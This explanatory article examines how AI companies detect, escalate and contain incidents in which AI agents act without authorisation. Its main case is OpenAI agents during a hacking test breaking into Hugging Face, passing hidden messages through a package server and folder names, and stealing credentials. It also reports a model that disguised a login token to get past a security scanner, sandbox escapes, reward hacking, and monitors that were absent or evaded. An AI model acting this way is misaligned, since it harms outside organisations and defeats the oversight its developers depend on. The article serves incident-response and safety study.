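# How companies respond when they discover their AI system has acted without authorisation

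## What counts as an AI system acting without authorisation

Companies sometimes discover that an AI system they build or use has done something nobody allowed. On 20 July 2026, staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, were investigating odd activity on its research computers when they found evidence that AI models being tested there had broken into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the break-in four days earlier without knowing who was responsible. Nobody at OpenAI had told the models to attack it. OpenAI explained in a technical report that August that it had been testing how well the models could hack, and that they had entered Hugging Face's systems to try to solve the test.

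An unauthorised action is something an AI system does that neither its operator nor the affected party permitted, and that no person directed. If a bank hires testers to attack its network with AI and the AI gets in, the bank has authorised the break-in. If a company knowingly lets its system attack a competitor, the attack is the company's own act. In the July incident, OpenAI had permitted attacks only on the practice targets inside its test, and Hugging Face had permitted none. The absence of human direction matters just as much as the absence of permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the event evidence that AI systems can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed".

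The AI systems that act without authorisation are mostly agents. An agent is an AI model given tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and left to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent that goes wrong can delete a database before anyone reads its output.

Misalignment, a related but imprecise term, means that an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend. The July agents are a clear example. Most already had the answer the test required, which they could work out from code on the public internet. They had also read that the test checked how a solver had found the answer, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attacks could not have raised their scores. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, which means completing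 a task in an unintended way that earns a higher score.

An action can be unauthorised even where misalignment is doubtful. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had got into the real systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the exercises. The models attacked what they took to be practice targets, and Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure.

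That seems fair for some of the runs and too generous for others. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. An older model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked the same company in four separate runs. It eventually recognised in all four that the system was real, but never stopped because of this. The actions were unauthorised however one judges the models, because the three organisations had agreed to none of them and Anthropic had not meant the organisations to be targets.

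The developer trains a model, and the deployer puts it to use. OpenAI was both in July, but often they are different parties. In December 2025 a photographer in Greece asked Antigravity, a Google tool in which agents write and run code, to sort some files, and it reportedly deleted the entire contents of a hard drive. The photographer admitted having trusted the agent too much, according to *AI agents behaving badly*, an article from the accountants' professional body ICAEW. Google had built the tool, but whether the deletion was authorised depended on the customer's permission. Having separate parties also complicates any investigation, since the deployer may hold the records of what happened while only the developer can examine the model.

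### Misuse, attacks and ordinary faults

Misuse is when a person directs an AI system to do harm. Hugging Face at first took the July break-in for something like this. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an "attacker" whose agents ran either on a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or on a freely downloadable one, and the company reported the break-in to law enforcement. By then it had analysed a log of more than 17,000 events and still could not tell which model was involved. The victim of an unauthorised action may be unable to tell it from a crime without learning from the operator whether anyone ordered it.

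An outside attack targets the company's own systems. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, was attacked in March 2026, when attackers stole a key that gave access to AI models. METR (2026) distinguished the theft from the question of whether any agent had hacked third parties during METR's tests. An attack is harder to distinguish from an agent's own unauthorised action when an outsider works through the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent will read. Security specialists call this prompt injection. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, a 2025 paper, classes it as a contextual cause of agent incidents, as distinct from causes in the system itself, such as its training data, and cognitive causes, such as misunderstanding a request. Prompt injection belongs with attacks because a person directed the action. A company will often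 not know that prompt injection occurred until it has read the agent's logs.

An ordinary software fault exists whether or not anyone finds it or an AI agent uses it. Artifactory, the program that supplied software packages to OpenAI's test machines, had a bug in how it renewed access passes. When given a forged pass, it returned a genuine one with administrator rights. The unauthorised action was the agents' use of this bug to take control of Artifactory.

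It can be hard to tell what an AI system is permitted to do on a website, because websites seldom spell out what they allow. *OpenAI's systems meddled with US government sites after going rogue* (Conger, Swanson and Kang) reported that OpenAI's agents had pulled data from the US Census Bureau's site using login details they found online. A spokesperson for the Commerce Department, which houses the bureau, replied that the information was open to anyone, and OpenAI said the episode was not a breach. Transluce, a research firm that studied the agents' activity on government sites, said the agents sometimes violated explicit usage policies. Surely an agent may read a public page but may not log in with somebody else's password, even if both give access to the same data. Transluce also found that the agents had tried and failed to hack an Education Department site. That attempt counts as unauthorised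 even though it had no real victim, because nobody had permitted it.

### Why no single department owns the problem

OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that the behaviour of agents does not always "fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The July event was a security breach involving stolen credentials and a compromised network. It was also a defect in a system the company had built, and a research finding about how models behave when they can't complete a task. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. Most companies assign security breaches, defects and research findings to different people, who have different views on what to keep confidential.

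Security teams keep a flaw quiet until someone has fixed it. OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other firms' software, does not commit to strict publication timelines. OpenAI may publish if, for example, the vendor agrees or credible evidence shows that attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that is developing a framework for AI incidents, notes the accepted rule that a flaw widely known to attackers can be widely discussed. More care makes sense when almost nobody knows about the flaw.

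Engineers who run a product also use blameless post-mortems, which look for the causes of a failure without assigning blame. Anthropic invoked this practice in July. Such a review helps whoever must repair the system, but the company need not publish it. Researchers do publish, but on their own schedule, and usually about how a model tends to behave rather than what it did in a particular incident. OpenAI acknowledged this after a later case, in which its agents had filled a disused German wiki with posts. In a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*, the company wrote that it was "past time" to settle how to share "misalignment incidents, not just misalignment properties of our models". OpenAI had handled the wiki case as misalignment and the Hugging Face case as a security incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises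 a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The same division appears in the written rules and the scholarship. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has one part on critical safety incidents and a separate chapter on security risk. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers harms that an AI system causes and excludes incidents in which outsiders compromise one, though it acknowledges that the two can be related. The July 2026 incident fits both categories, because OpenAI's system caused the harm and, from Hugging Face's perspective, an outsider had broken in.

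Many people take part in the response. On-call engineers, who are on duty when an automatic alarm goes off, usually see the problem first. A security team traces the intrusion and blocks it. Safety researchers read the agents' recorded reasoning and try to explain the behaviour. Lawyers work out what the company must disclose and what it may be liable for. Executives can order a costly halt to research, and the board is supposed to make sure they do so when they should. In July, according to OpenAI, teams from across the company worked on the response and reported regularly to executives, with help from outside lawyers and from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm retained to assist those lawyers. A Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the response, and OpenAI (2026) said it was briefing the committee regularly.

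These people also have to decide whom to tell, and they can do so in three ways. Notification means telling an affected party privately what happened to it. A regulatory report goes to a public authority, usually within a legal deadline. Publication means telling everyone. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July, notified the affected organisations on 27 July, except one it could not reach, and published on 30 July. A company can do one of these without the others. According to The Next Web, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires reports of serious incidents to go to the EU's AI Office and to national authorities, and the public does not see them. A message to a government agency is not always a regulatory report. When OpenAI told the US Securities and Exchange Commission about its agents' activity on the commission's website, this was a notification,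 because the commission owned the affected site.

### How often it happens

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI systems act without authorisation. The most systematic count comes from METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the count at 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

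METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents. Of these, 18 came from METR's own tests, where it picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards (the reports a developer issues alongside a new model) and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR's category is also wider than unauthorised action, since it includes an agent that merely lies to its user about finished work.

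METR scored each incident on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope (overreach) and what it did to avoid detection (deception). Twenty-five incidents involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look, but no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the logs. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" overreached or deceived in order to finish them or seem to. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, though not to hide a large one from an active investigation.

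Anthropic's review is a rare case that gives the total number of runs as well as the number of incidents. The company searched 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six that led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. That rate is low, but a company that performs hundreds of thousands of runs can expect several such cases. The rate also covers only hacking exercises and only the most serious kind of result, so it is a poor guide to how often agents act without authorisation in everyday office use.

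Surveys of office use report far higher figures. Dataiku, which sells software for managing AI, commissioned the Harris Poll to question 685 chief information officers in eight countries. Overall, 31% reported an incident that affected the business or its customers, and another 48% of the full sample said they had caught the problem before it did any damage. *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent has gone rogue* (Cawley, 2026) puts the British share reporting an incident with such effects at 53%. But according to Gulf News' *Rapid rogue AI containment remains a challenge*, the question was about agents that violated "business intent, policy or expectations" while still operating within their technical parameters. That would include an agent that sent a tactless email but arguably exclude one that broke out of its technical limits, as OpenAI's did.

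Salt Security, which sells protection for such systems, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% had a confirmed or suspected case in the past year of an agent taking an action that was not "intended, expected, or authorized". Both surveys are decent evidence that agents often surprise the businesses using them, but neither can show how often an agent does something that nobody permitted.

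The public record of serious cases is almost certainly incomplete. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern", but more have emerged since. In a letter to OpenAI that September, the US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) quoted an employee who had told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Some incidents also go unnoticed until a company looks for them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure, about three months after the earliest of its own incidents, and the two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

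## How warnings reach someone who can act

Anthropic had to search old records to find its incidents. At OpenAI, some staff saw agents misbehaving in late May 2026, more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand what the agents were doing until an alert on 19 July, and it took another day to connect the agents with Hugging Face.

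A warning usually goes through several steps before anyone acts on it, and it can get lost at any of them. A monitoring tool or an employee picks up a signal. Whoever reads it first classifies it, perhaps as a security breach, a broken test or something unimportant. That person may then escalate it, which means passing it up to someone with the authority to act, who decides what to do.

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* states that OpenAI "knew in late May" that its models were reaching the open internet. One team had seen it happen, but the leaders who handled the next security incident, in early July, still did not know about the message board the agents had built.

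OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published on 26 August with a shorter summary, gives the fullest account of who knew what. No independent party has checked that account, because METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's own investigation.

| Date (2026) | What reached OpenAI's staff | Days until the 19 July alert |
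|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw forbidden internet access | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network | 22 |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of a server | 14 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had broken in | 3 |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, so the 54 days overstate how long OpenAI had to prevent the break-in. By 11 July, about 46 days had passed since the first sighting, 14 since the June alert and six since the discovery of the compromised server.

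### The sighting in late May

Many of OpenAI's agents shared one login to Artifactory, the package server. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a file it needed for its task left a note on Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. None of this required hacking. But by 26 May, agents had also learned to make Artifactory fetch outside web pages, which gave them internet access that OpenAI had meant to deny them.

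Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not named the team or said how it interpreted what it saw. The team may well have taken it for ordinary cheating, since models in training often look up answers on public websites. OpenAI acknowledges that cheating is hard to distinguish from a clever shortcut. An agent on the internet was also not alarming in itself, because the rules differed between jobs and OpenAI let some agents browse through a controlled service.

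The team probably saw only a small part of what was happening. On 26 May other OpenAI agents, working on unrelated research, used login keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed to create a repository on the platform. They then built a relay there for reaching other websites. OpenAI has found no evidence that this episode led to the July break-in, and it has not said whether anyone noticed it at the time.

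The failure to escalate also affected how OpenAI trained its next model. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) pieced together the dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. By his timeline, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. This model appears to have driven most of the attack on Hugging Face. If whoever approved the training run had been told of the May sighting, they would have had about 16 days to close the board before training began.

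### The June alert

On 27 June a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep in its research environment. In a port sweep, a program tries the numbered entry points of computers on a network to find out which ones respond. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, the hacking test that the agents were taking. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

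OpenAI gives no reason for this advice, but presumably the alert seemed harmless once it had been explained. Some scanning is normal in a hacking test, but this test gave the agents no reason to communicate with one another or to move through OpenAI's network.

The responders also did not know that the agents had used the flaw in Artifactory's access passes the previous evening to obtain administrator rights, and had created two accounts for themselves. Nobody at OpenAI discovered this for another eight days, and in that time the agents installed add-ons that let them run their own commands on the server. There is also no sign that the responders knew about the sighting in May. Someone with both pieces of information would have seen that the message board was at least a month old and that agents in more than one kind of work were using it.

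### The compromised server and the restart

The next warning came from an outage late on 4 July, when the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident. They found the unauthorised accounts and add-ons and realised that the agents had taken administrator control of the server.

This time the staff classified the event correctly, at least as a security matter. They took the server offline, blocked the flaw, and told JFrog, which makes Artifactory. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board, which OpenAI describes as a side effect. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

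On-call staff had identified the board on 27 June, but the leaders of incident response still did not know about it, or at least did not understand why the agents' messages mattered. The information had failed to travel within incident response, as well as from the team that made the May sighting. The leaders fixed a compromised server without knowing that a large group of agents was also working together against the limits OpenAI had set.

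Earlier accounts suggest that the leaders may have known about the messages when they restarted the tests, which would make their decision much harder to defend. Fortune's *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), which draws on the Black Hat talk, reports that OpenAI discovered the messages in early July and then revoked the agents' ability to post them. Willison's timeline likewise places OpenAI's deletion of the messages after the outage. OpenAI's August account is more specific and I think probably right, but it is also more favourable to the leaders.

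The repairs soon failed. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they started a new message board by writing messages into folder names. OpenAI notes that these agents came from a model trained while the first board was still running.

### How OpenAI found out

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers 9 to 13 July and includes an early stage in which the agents worked through other organisations' systems. OpenAI has reported no alert from those days. It had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it was not running them on these tests.

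Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. Apparently nobody at OpenAI yet suspected its own agents, although Hugging Face had described a swarm of AI agents working from short-lived sandboxes (isolated virtual computers). OpenAI had been running a great many hacking agents in sandboxes that same week. The connection, which looks obvious now, would have been much less obvious to someone who had never heard of the message board.

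The alert that finally led to the discovery came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, when a monitoring tool detected unusual requests to OpenAI's identity systems. By then the agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, separately from their attack on Hugging Face. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them in response to the break-in to its own systems, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

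If the agents had attacked only Hugging Face, OpenAI would presumably still have learned about it eventually, but from the victim. Hugging Face's investigators had already come across the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so they would presumably have asked OpenAI about it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore seems too pessimistic when he suggests in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that OpenAI might never have noticed.

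### Knight Capital's unread emails

Companies missed warnings about automated systems long before they had AI agents. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that ran for 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

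A technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When customers' orders reached that server, they set off old code called Power Peg, which could no longer detect when it had filled an order and kept trading. The system made 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders.

The first warning came at around 8:01 that morning, when an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. OpenAI's responders in June, by contrast, read their warning, investigated it and understood a good deal of it.

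Once the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw an unusually large position building up in one account. Their monitoring tool didn't show the account's $2 million limit or raise an alarm when trading exceeded it. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team tried to repair the fault while trading continued. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. The SEC concluded that the team had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect. OpenAI's on-call staff seem to have lacked similar guidance in June, since the company is only now defining which kinds of agent behaviour require escalation.

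Knight could also have learned from an earlier loss of nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in live trading. According to the SEC, Knight responded to such events only by preventing "the exact problem at hand" from recurring. OpenAI's repairs in early July were open to the same criticism, because they closed the routes OpenAI knew about and the agents found new ones almost at once.

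### Allowing for hindsight

OpenAI concedes that it missed chances to respond earlier. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary published the same day, it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident. Mowshowitz objects to the weaker wording. The difference matters because only "should have" implies that OpenAI fell short of what the situation required.

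Anyone judging these decisions now is prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows that it happened. Judging them fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. If OpenAI's on-call staff saw a hundred port sweeps a month from hacking tests and none led to harm, stopping the test every time would have been disruptive and would usually have achieved nothing. OpenAI has not published how many such alerts were harmless. The SEC's order also does not record how many emails of this kind Knight's staff received on an ordinary day.

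The early signs may have been easy to miss, though the evidence is indirect. METR found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched in the July tests used the main message board. Willison (2026) could see how a company might overlook "a tiny subset" of agents leaving messages in filenames. OpenAI's later review of one training run found that serious cases of unauthorised communication rose sharply while the overall rate stayed fairly constant, so staff who tracked only the overall rate would have seen little change.

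This is a decent defence of the team that made the sighting in May, at least as far as the notes are concerned, but a weaker defence of the decision in June. By then the responders had picked out the signal and worked out what was causing it. The relevant question was now how often supposedly isolated agents turn out to be communicating and moving through the company's network, rather than how often port sweeps are harmless. This deserved escalation even if it was rare, and leaders needed to hear about it even more if it was common, because that would mean OpenAI's isolation was failing regularly.

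According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's biggest and most alarming failure was not passing this information on. That seems right, at least for June. But OpenAI could act on a comparable warning. On 20 July, according to the broadcaster KQED, it disclosed that it had paused a different unreleased model, which had escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Perhaps a post on a public website is harder to explain away than odd traffic on an internal network.

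It is less clear that stopping the test on 27 June would have prevented the break-in. By then the persistent model had been training with access to the board for more than two weeks, and in July its agents needed only about a day to build another board. A short pause followed by the same repairs might only have delayed the attack. Escalation would have helped mainly because the leaders would have known what they were dealing with before they decided to restart.

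### Severity-based triggers

OpenAI's main remedy is a set of severity-based escalation triggers, which are written rules that assign a severity level to certain kinds of behaviour and require a particular response at each level. OpenAI says the rules will cover behaviour such as attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. The company also plans to specify which teams must take part in a response and who has the authority to pause, isolate or restart a system.

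The triggers would probably have made the most difference in May. The team had seen both unauthorised coordination and a breached boundary, so it would have had to report them even if it did not find them worrying. That report could have reached the leaders before the persistent model began training. In June the same two triggers would have applied, and the on-call staff could not have settled the matter on their own. By 5 July the leaders would have had two earlier reports to consider alongside the compromised server.

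OpenAI's monitors now page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts, and OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The June test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it, but under the new rule staff would have to justify letting it continue.

On 19 July, responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 UTC, more than five and a half hours after the alert. The agents had already stolen credentials at 14:43 and used them to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. A pause at 12:33, half an hour after the alert, would have come more than two hours before that theft.

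Much depends on how OpenAI defines terms such as "false positive", and it had not published those definitions by its August report, when it was still developing the triggers. The responders in June correctly traced the port sweep to a hacking test, and someone in a hurry might conclude from this that the alert was false. The rule would have stopped the test only if "false positive" meant that the agents had not crossed a boundary, rather than that somebody could explain why they had.

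OpenAI also says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so detecting the July agents is a fairly easy test. OpenAI has not reported how many false alarms these monitors would have raised. A warning of a day or so is also short compared with the two weeks that OpenAI's staff had after the June alert, although monitors running since May would presumably have raised the alarm earlier too.

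False alarms will matter more as monitoring expands. OpenAI now requires these monitors on all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitors produce too many alerts, staff may stop acting on them, just as Knight's staff did not act on their emails. Better models should reduce the number of alerts somewhat. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks, the newer Astra model drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

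Hugging Face uses AI to sort through its security signals, and it credits its detection of the break-in to correlating several of them. OpenAI's signals from May and June would have meant much more together than separately, but no one who could act had both.

Even a well-designed trigger needs someone to respond. The June alert came on a Saturday, those of 5 and 19 July came on Sundays, and the agents did much of their work inside Hugging Face over a weekend. OpenAI has not blamed weekend staffing for anything that went wrong, but Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a severe one pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI is building a system that would end a test automatically if the people it pages do not answer.

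## Stopping the system and deciding when to restart it

Containment means stopping the system and cutting off its access while investigators establish the facts. Whoever responds to a serious alert has to decide how much to stop, from a single test to a whole class of research. After the alert on 19 July 2026, OpenAI first ended the test, then stopped more work as it learned how many models and computers the problem involved. Within about a month, it had halted a whole class of research.

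| Step | When OpenAI took it (2026) | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| End the run | From 17:37 UTC on 19 July | Somebody launches the same test again |
| Block the task | 20 July | The same models misbehave in other work |
| Cut network access | 20 July | Agents do damage inside the company's own network |
| Withdraw the model | By 23 July, with one more version on 29 July | Models trained from it keep its habits |
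| Stop training its relatives | 25 July | Unrelated models have learned similar habits |
| Pause a class of work | In stages from late July | The problem lies outside that class |

### What the early steps cost

Stopping a run early normally loses the results it would have produced. In July those results were already spoilt, because the agents were sharing notes and hunting for answers, so their scores no longer showed what one model could do alone. Waiting did far more harm, as the agents gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research computers in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns. OpenAI says it stopped the tests shortly after investigating the alert, which implies that the investigation took up most of the delay.

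Blocking a task can limit what a company knows about its own models. OpenAI uses tests like ExploitGym to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. On 20 July it made ExploitGym impossible to launch, and it did not automatically allow less risky hacking tests to resume. The timing was bad because by 7 August OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability it classes as critical.

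Cutting network access also affects researchers whose agents have done nothing wrong. OpenAI at first blocked all outside connections for jobs on the affected research system. It then removed Artifactory from that system, although many ordinary jobs relied on Artifactory to install software. OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

Ending the runs did not remove everything the agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents from a different internal model had found keys that earlier agents had left in storage and used them to regain administrator control. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI also began rebuilding the whole cluster.

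Cleaning up this fast can destroy evidence, but OpenAI's responders seem to have been careful to preserve it. When they took Artifactory offline on 5 July, they kept its stored data. On 20 July they preserved the files that agents had placed on an outside storage service and removed them from public view. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials that connected the two companies' investigations. If the responders had only deleted the files, OpenAI might have had to wait for Hugging Face to recognise the name of its server.

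### Withdrawing the model and its relatives

By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the attack. The company had also locked down the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the persistent model and the models derived from it. It is odd that anything remained to stop if the earlier shutdown was complete.

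The shutdown was not quite complete when OpenAI announced on 28 July that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the prototype. The next day it shut down another saved version from the same family, which had seen little use. Ten days after the alert, OpenAI was evidently still finding out where these models were running.

There were good reasons to go beyond the one model. A model trained from another can inherit its habits, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded some of the habits behind the attack, such as probing for weaknesses in the surrounding computers. OpenAI was also vague at first about which models had taken part. Fortune (2026) quoted its president, Greg Brockman, as saying that a combination of models was responsible and that the company had named only two. The August report attributed the Hugging Face break-in to those two, and part of the separate attack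 on OpenAI's own computers to a third.

The lockdown made the incident harder to study. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, METR reported that it could not run the persistent model. OpenAI had told METR that its own researchers could not run it either. METR could read what the agents had written in July, but could not test whether the model would have behaved differently under, for example, a plain instruction to leave outside systems alone.

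Locking away a model that has just broken into another company is a sensible precaution, and a simpler explanation than one reader's suspicion that OpenAI was protecting research secrets. But the break-in justifies a few weeks of lockdown better than a permanent one. OpenAI encrypted the model rather than deleting it, so a small team could presumably still study it on computers with no outside connection.

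### Pausing a whole class of work

Right after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored code execution fairly quickly with tighter restrictions, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, including successful cheating.

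The disruption went beyond the two-week pause. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August, and in mid-August many jobs involving Astra were waiting to move to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and tests continued, so the halt was never complete. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not quantify them. It did estimate that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being monitored, and this extra computing will be needed for as long as the monitoring continues.

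A second pause came on 25 September, when OpenAI stopped training its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026), OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to have to pause again as other problems emerged. It is unclear whether OpenAI has lifted this pause or, if it has, when it did so and what convinced it that the safeguards were good enough.

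### A model that OpenAI restricted and then restored

Before the July incident came to light, OpenAI had already paused and restarted the model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. It had also disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry.

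The GitHub post came from a test in which the model had to find faster ways to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then followed the benchmark's public instructions instead, which said to submit results through GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but pausing the model could not undo the disclosure, because other participants had already seen the new technique. Several later record-setting entries cited it.

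In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and had its program put them back together later. It told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows the whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity.

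Some of those judgements look generous. In one missed case, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on that machine, and the command did no harm only because it timed out. In another, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing environments. OpenAI seems to have given some weight to the lack of harm, which is a poor guide to what the model would do another time.

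Even so, OpenAI was more careful with this restart than with the one on 7 July, when it resumed its hacking tests after closing the routes it knew about. Before restoring limited access here, it tried to change how the model behaved and checked whether the change worked. On 20 July it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since access was restored. But it left these safeguards off during the July hacking tests because it wanted to measure what its models could do without them.

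### Who may stop and who may restart

When the session monitor pauses the long-running model, the user can review what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. This is convenient, but the user also wants the work finished. For severe alerts in training and testing, the safety, security and research teams that OpenAI pages under the 30-minute rule decide instead. These are two ways to assign decision rights, the written rules on who may pause, isolate or restart a system.

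In August, OpenAI said it would clarify these rights for misalignment incidents, including who decides about notifying affected parties and returning to normal work. It explained that these incidents can require specialists from several teams, so it needed to make clear who was responsible for what.

OpenAI's report on the summer suggests that it had been unclear who could stop or restart the tests. In June, the on-call staff "advised" that the hacking test did not need to stop, but the report does not make clear who had the final say or whether the staff could have stopped the test themselves. It also gives 7 July as the date the tests resumed, but does not identify who approved the restart.

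It makes sense to let many people stop a run but only a few restart one. If someone stops a harmless test, the company loses some computing time and can run the test again. Restarting a dangerous test can do irreversible damage, and the agents were inside Hugging Face four days after the July restart. Stopping a large training run is a harder decision, because a pause may hold up many people's work. An engineer on duty at night will probably hesitate to order a pause unless the rules make clear that a reasonable false alarm will not count against them.

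Authority to stop a system is also of limited use to someone who cannot find every copy of it. OpenAI is building tools that would let responders halt tests across the company by type of job, agent or task. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without a human decision.

OpenAI now approves the restart of each job separately, with conditions on the job's network access, monitoring and review. Safety and alignment research moves to the new secure systems first. The largest training run was to wait until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the models behave as intended, but OpenAI did not specify in August how much evidence would be enough.

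### Would catching an AI be enough to make a company stop?

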